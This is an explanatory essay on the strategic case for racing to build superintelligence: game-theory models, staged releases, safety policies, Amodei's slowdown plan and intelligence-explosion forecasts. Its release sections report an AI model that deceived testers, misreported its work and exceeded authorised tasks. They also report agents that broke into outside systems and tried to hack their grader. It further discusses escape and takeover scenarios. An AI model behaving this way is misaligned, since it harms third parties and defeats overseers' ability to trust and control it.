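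The same arithmetic makes it hard for states to agree on restraint. If a good treaty needs five states to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of blocking as a form of the same problem.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that a state that believes this should be very reluctant to race.

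If losing means being at a rival's mercy, the state that is behind has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The leader escapes this danger only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do, in which case they are not racing and it has no need to race either.
- It can keep the project secret, which is unlikely given how much energy, equipment and staff the project would need.
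- Its rivals believe they can still win, which means that the race is close and nobody has time for caution.

The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its work by spying, but rivals who can't steal it have a stronger reason to attack.

The leader could also lose control of what it builds. A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it were far ahead of other states' AI as well as their armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably require extremely fast improvement, which would leave safety researchers less time to adapt their methods. If a system powerful enough to provide that advantage escaped, it would also be stronger than any army sent to stop it.

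If the leading country did keep control of its system, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. The United States could therefore lose its own democracy by winning a race meant to protect liberal democracy.

The argument's strength is that it is conditional on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage. If the advantage would be less decisive, it matters less who gets superintelligence first. The argument applies less well to a company that only wants to stay near the frontier and influence how others behave, because such a company need not believe in a decisive advantage.

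Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

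Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Much of their work is testing whether models are dangerous, which is of little use if the race keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. Legislatures and diplomats would also have less time to respond, since they cannot double their speed.

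Katzke and Futerman admit that a self-interested state might still race. In their example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

They argue that this example leaves out what cooperation could achieve. They think states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

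With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end up with a trust dilemma, but their final payoffs are 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, the chance would have to be above one in three for a state to hold back.

Both sets of numbers are illustrations, and a supporter of racing could choose others. The disagreement is about whether a state would be better off under mutual restraint than if it raced alone and won. A purely self-interested state might prefer to win if winning would be safe and bring lasting dominance, but it would not if winning would probably lead to a war, an uncontrolled AI or a coup.

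Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung contributed to that paper and to both *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so the three are not independent confirmation.

### Can a leader afford to be careful?

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that a large lead gives the leader room to be cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows, and with a big enough lead it takes full precautions. But this also counts against some well-meaning entrants,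 because a newcomer that almost catches the leader removes the lead that could have allowed the leader to be more careful.

The United States does seem to have a lead it could use to make AI safer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this puts it one to two years ahead. That is about as much time as Amodei (2026) wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that developers should slow down, and that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

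Under Amodei's plan, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What*, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Computing power is an imperfect measure of that lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies, short of chips and capital, have turned to more efficient designs to keep up.

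A more serious difficulty is that individual companies decide how to use a country's lead. America may be a year or two ahead of China, but an American laboratory that slows down by itself may lose to another American laboratory within months. Amodei's plan therefore depends on close competitors in democratic countries agreeing on limits, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.

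The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that Trump rejected a slowdown.

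Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what counts as a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and a company that leads in September may be behind in October. He also warns that a large American lead might prompt China to act while it still could, for instance against Taiwan. In that case a longer lead would give the United States more time for safety work but also give China more reason to attack.

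The other main reply is that a careful group that stays out leaves the frontier to less careful ones. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not fully answer this. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no state is ever in that situation. The case against racing is therefore least developed where premise 1 is strictly true, and premise 4 depends heavily on premise 1.

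A group that stays out of the race can still try to raise *b*, the chance in the first calculation of a good outcome when somebody else wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This approach is limited because, as Anthropic said in *Core views*, some safety research requires frontier models, and somebody has to build them.

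### Does talk of a race create one?

In a trust dilemma, each side's beliefs about the other can decide the outcome. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to hold back should hold back too. If speeches about winning the race persuade it that the chance is only 20%, it should race, even though nothing else has changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could make racing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

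Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the risks of race rhetoric as early as 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first published in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh examined whether China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and secure lasting dominance. He concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind it comes from technology companies, which benefit if governments believe that regulation helps China.

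The public evidence mostly supports him on China's present aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download their trained parameters. They would not expect any of this in a real race. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They added that the United States had not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it had repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

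This evidence is limited because a government that wanted superintelligence might not announce it. China's aims could also change quickly if American systems began to look militarily decisive, and Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up, whatever their government intends.

American plans for caution can sound like plans to win the AI race. Amodei's proposal combines a slowdown with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Anthropic has written that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto. But the rhetoric has not ruled out all cooperation. Washington has since taken steps towards a hotline with China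 for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Even if China is not racing, it may reach dangerous systems soon after the United States does. But whether it is racing affects how it would respond to an American slowdown. A racer would use the slowdown to get ahead, while a follower that learns from American models and methods would probably slow down too, at least for a while, because it would have less to copy.

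## How has the argument affected what is tested, released and held back?

The argument for being first can support either withholding a finished AI model or releasing it. A company has a reason to withhold the model if it trusts nobody else with it. If it expects a less careful rival to release something similar within months, it has a reason to release its own now or to spend less on safeguards. AI developers have made both arguments, sometimes in the same announcement.

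### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was an early staged release, in which a developer gives a model only to selected users, or to them first, because it thinks general access is too risky.

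OpenAI alone decided to hold back the full model, based on the quality of its writing and a guess about what people would do with it. A few university researchers got early access to the larger versions so that they could study possible misuse. The decision also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, which some critics suspected was the purpose. In August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University trained and released their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI's decision could have delayed public access to such a model by about six months at most.

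Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing each new model fairly early so that society can adapt to it. The harmless outcome shows that a developer can misjudge the danger of its own model, even when it knows that model better than anyone else. The caution may still have been reasonable, since a nine-month delay did little harm and nobody knew what would happen. OpenAI's attitude also changed quickly, and by October 2022 Altman wanted to release a model much stronger than GPT-2 for people to run at home.

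### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

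Anthropic chose the users itself. The eleven organisations that joined Project Glasswing at its launch were all American and included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to repair their software first. Premise 1 therefore justified only a temporary restriction. If Anthropic had thought nobody would catch up, it could have withheld the model indefinitely. In the same announcement, Anthropic also called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so the same danger was a reason both to restrict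 the model and to develop AI quickly.

Most outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were overhyped for that reason. The UK's AI Security Institute, which did get access, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

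In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined public evidence from about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

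The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools. Epoch AI still concluded that making such a model widely available would probably force everyone to repair software much faster. The restriction therefore had a real basis, although Anthropic's most striking examples, the flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, showed the model's ability to find flaws, where the evidence of a leap was weaker.

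The partners gained a head start, and so did the people who rely on their software. Anthropic became a supplier to much of the world's software industry, and had already set the price that partners would pay once their free use ran out. Everyone else had to wait, though not for long:

- On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people.
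- On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. When Fable 5 detects a dangerous request, a weaker model answers instead, as ITPro describes. Existing partners could move to the less restricted Mythos 5.
- On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody.
- In late June the government let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.
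- On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. By then it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments, so the 2 June statement may only have meant that the work was unfinished. But Anthropic also expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which gave it a commercial reason not to wait too long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

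Anthropic used the argument in another way after the government's order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that officials had heard of a way round the model's safeguards. It says it reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that its safeguards reduced Fable's risks to about the level of models already on the market. In April Anthropic had treated the model as exceptional, but by June it defended the public version as no more dangerous than its competitors' products. The two positions are consistent if the safeguards work, which the government doubted.

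In the same month, Amodei called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, with mandatory outside testing and protections against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected that the order met none of these standards, since it came as a letter that did not explain the security concern in detail. According to MeriTalk, the government restored access after the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In less than three months, the decision about who could use the most capable models had passed from one company to a government department, without any settled public procedure.

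### The cryptography findings

Developers can also withhold discoveries that their models make. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses and urge everyone to switch to them.

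The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for GPT-2. A browser's maker can often send every user a repair within days of someone finding a flaw, but when the mathematics of a widely used encryption code has a weakness, every organisation has to replace the code. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need until the first half of 2027 just to convert their own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*.

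Very few people can judge the evidence. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed a new and valid discovery. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing and the matter was a big deal, but he could not give all the details. Briefed firms can prepare with knowledge that others lack. The NSA may gain in another way, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The companies have not said when they will publish more.

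They have also given outsiders less to check than Anthropic did in April, when it published cryptographic hashes for software flaws that it could not yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which anyone can later use to confirm that the document has not changed. The joint statement contains nothing similar.

The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research and continue it only in small teams that coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appear to be continuing their tests. Their statement says that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will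 not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies keep looking for weaknesses because somebody else may find them, and keep quiet about them because of the harm that person could do. Both reasons are sound, but as long as they hold, a few companies and agencies will keep learning about weaknesses in everyone's security that nobody else can examine.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

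Most frontier developers have a written safety policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The early policies were close to promises to stop. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

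OpenAI's version of April 2025 added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

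Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions in response to rivals from the start, and these have since become broader. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 a footnote extended this to cases where any frontier developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

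Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI similarly argues that once a rival has released a dangerous system, the risk to the world is already higher, and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to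 reduce it.

This reasoning works best for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules on another model may inconvenience honest users and prevent very little crime. The reasoning works much less well for loss of control. If a rival's model escapes its developer, that does not justify a second escape, which would add to the danger.

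Rules of this kind can also lower standards across the industry. Suppose several developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and one has safeguards rated 4. If the rules let the others drop to just above the lowest, they can all move to 5, and the least careful company has in effect set the standard. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether its own change meets the condition.

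Anthropic's promise to delay works in the opposite direction, because it applies when the company is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team likewise takes more care as its lead grows. A company in a close contest could always say its lead was too small to justify a delay.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI instead cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model deceived people more often than its predecessor and did not always say accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI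 Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. OpenAI was under strong competitive pressure, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference. The decision shows that fear of rivals does not always lead a company to release a model. OpenAI had also announced that it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools.

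But the decision also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and OpenAI's models had already broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and an Australian health database that summer. The decision also delayed OpenAI less than it might have, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers liked, that seemed dangerous mainly to other people, and that a competitor was about to match.

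### A plan to slow down and stay ahead

Two weeks before OpenAI cancelled Astra, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He gave two main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

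His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for others, but did not commit to slowing down alone.

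The plan would also slow China to preserve America's lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that, besides the limits on chip sales, Amodei wants the government to stop smugglers and to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the answers of stronger ones) without permission. He believes these measures would significantly widen the lead over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik gives its version of a Chinese state newspaper's report. A wider lead would also allow a longer slowdown.

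These measures will be hard to carry out. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and its companies can remotely rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres. NDTV reports that Chinese companies have kept narrowing the gap despite the existing controls.

The measures also make the third step harder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. In KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if America wants to work with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced computing. Amodei could reply that rivals with opposed interests have signed arms treaties before. But China would have to accept limits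 on AI from countries that openly intended to stay ahead of it, and the plan includes little about what China would get in return.

### Should the leading company set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to set the terms. When Amodei published the plan, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei's concern evidently comes second to his commercial ambitions, since it has not led him to delay the share sale.

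This criticism applies even if everyone acts in good faith. Limiting everyone's rate of progress tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits the leading company most. Rules that require other developers to adopt Anthropic's testing and auditing would cost Anthropic least. Karpf expects pressures like these to weaken good intentions, and he would rather have the government enforce the rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

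Amodei can fairly answer that he has asked for much of this. He wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, and his proposal in June would have given the state power to block his own products. Alberto adds that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he could impose any. The heads of three rival laboratories also supported the plan, and they would have had little reason to if it served only Anthropic.

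Karpf is still right that a company should not choose the limits on itself and its competitors. But the US government, which would have to set those limits instead, does not want to slow AI down. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He will probably not limit the pace of development soon, and if companies agreed on a pace among themselves, the public would have no say in it.

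### Would slowing down help China?

Leavy (2026) makes a more detailed version of Trump's objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. As Leavy reads the plan, a model needs an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months.

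Astral Codex Ten replies that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, which is tiny compared with America's lead in computing power. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because they believe China will win, but a weaker defence of Amodei's plan, which could use up most of that lead.

*America First*, an essay published on Substack, offers a reply that fits the plan better. It suggests that pacing American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere, though it describes its argument as speculative. That would follow if those models owe much of their progress to American ones, and there is some evidence that they do. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that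 many AI companies use the technique.

It also suggests that companies could keep their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while slowing their internal progress much less. But this would remove much of the plan's benefit for safety. Amodei is worried about AI that speeds up the development of its successors, which happens inside the laboratories whether or not the public can use the result. The gap between what a few companies have and what everyone else can see would also grow.

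Bauschard questions the assumption behind the dispute. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh a country's factories, energy supply and alliances.

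## Could the first project stop all others, and should it?

Amodei wants to keep China a few years behind. Some theorists want the winner of the race to go much further and stop everyone else from building advanced AI at all. This is the most extreme form of step 6 of the argument. Whether the winner could do this depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how big a lead the winner has. Even people who agree that AI might kill everyone disagree about whether the winner should do it.

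### How a lead of months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the two terms that most of this debate relies on. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making body that can prevent threats to its own position.

A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. A project could have the advantage and give it away, for example by publishing its models. States could also create a singleton by treaty, without anyone dominating anyone else first. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

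An intelligence explosion could give a decisive advantage to a project that starts only slightly ahead. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation helps so much with the research that the next takes half as long. A second project does the same work but starts three months later. The table shows the latest generation each project has finished.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
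|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2 |

The follower is always three months behind, but by the last row that delay means a gap of three generations. Something would have to slow the leader down before month 24, when it would reach infinitely many generations if the pattern continued. If every generation took 12 months instead, the follower would be one generation behind for three months of each year and at the same generation as the leader for the other nine.

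*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, argues that the size of the first project's advantage would depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. In the extreme case, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or prevent them from finishing their own AI. Forethought calls this speculative but thinks nobody can rule it out.

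### Is AI research already speeding up?

In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making research progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The report changed some forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect that a company will probably be able to replace a team of the world's best AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

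Forecasters who were this surprised in November could be surprised again, in either direction. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysis that matters most in judging whether a small lead could grow into a huge one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

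Sceptics think the returns will diminish. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their argument that each further advance in AI research takes more computing power and money than the last, and that AI can still automate only short pieces of the work. Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds a growing gap between the forecasts and this evidence. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet, but that is harder to maintain after METR's report.

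The remaining disagreement is about timing, and it is narrower than it sounds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports on a discussion between Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think the situation calls for a serious plan, and even a 20% chance within about two years is enough to justify one.

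### How far ahead are the leaders now?

The top developers' publicly available models are almost equally capable. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and is three points behind on another. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that the three-point gap appears only when Fable runs at its most expensive setting.

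Open-weight models are not far behind either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight release since 2024 with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

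Other measures give similar or somewhat larger gaps. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found open-weight models 4.4 months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* in Tom's Hardware. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private results are probably more reliable.

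These figures may understate the leaders' advantage. Developers keep stronger models for themselves and use them to help build the next generation. Few people can run even the best open-weight models at full strength. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, needs at least 64 specialised chips. A group that can download a model in a day may still be years away from having the computing power to do frontier research with it.

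### What could stop a leader from pulling away

In the table above, the follower does all the work itself, but a real follower could steal some of the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model could erase the whole lead at once, though the thief would still need chips to run it.

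Followers can also distil the leader's model. In July, the White House was already accusing Chinese companies of doing this, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it gives up the income that pays for its chips.

Chips and electricity limit the leader too. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, and new factories and power stations take years to build. These limits would slow an intelligence explosion that depended on more hardware, but would do much less to slow one that came from better software running on chips the leader already had. Much of the debate is therefore about whether AI can keep finding such software improvements.

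Finally, rivals can retaliate. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a losing state might attack the leader's data centres applies most strongly to a leader that plans to shut everyone else down. Forethought adds that other countries could demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. A leader would have to be almost certain it could disable a nuclear power's weapons before it could safely give that country orders.

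No developer appears to be close to a decisive strategic advantage today. To get one, a project would need a fast and sustained intelligence explosion, and it would have to prevent theft of the results and survive its rivals' reactions. But if such an explosion did happen, there might be little time to notice that a developer was getting close.

### Ruling the world without planning to

A project could end up governing the world even if nobody in it wanted to. Forethought describes how this might happen:

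1. A project builds AGI and succeeds in making it follow instructions.
2. Somebody has to decide whose instructions count when the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious answer is the project's governing board.
3. The AGI helps to build superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can check it.
4. The board now decides what happens to everyone else. It can give power back, but that is also its decision.

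The board makes its most important choice at step 2, when it may look like a routine matter of product design.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach step 4, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. A national project has no such authority above it. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong opponents.

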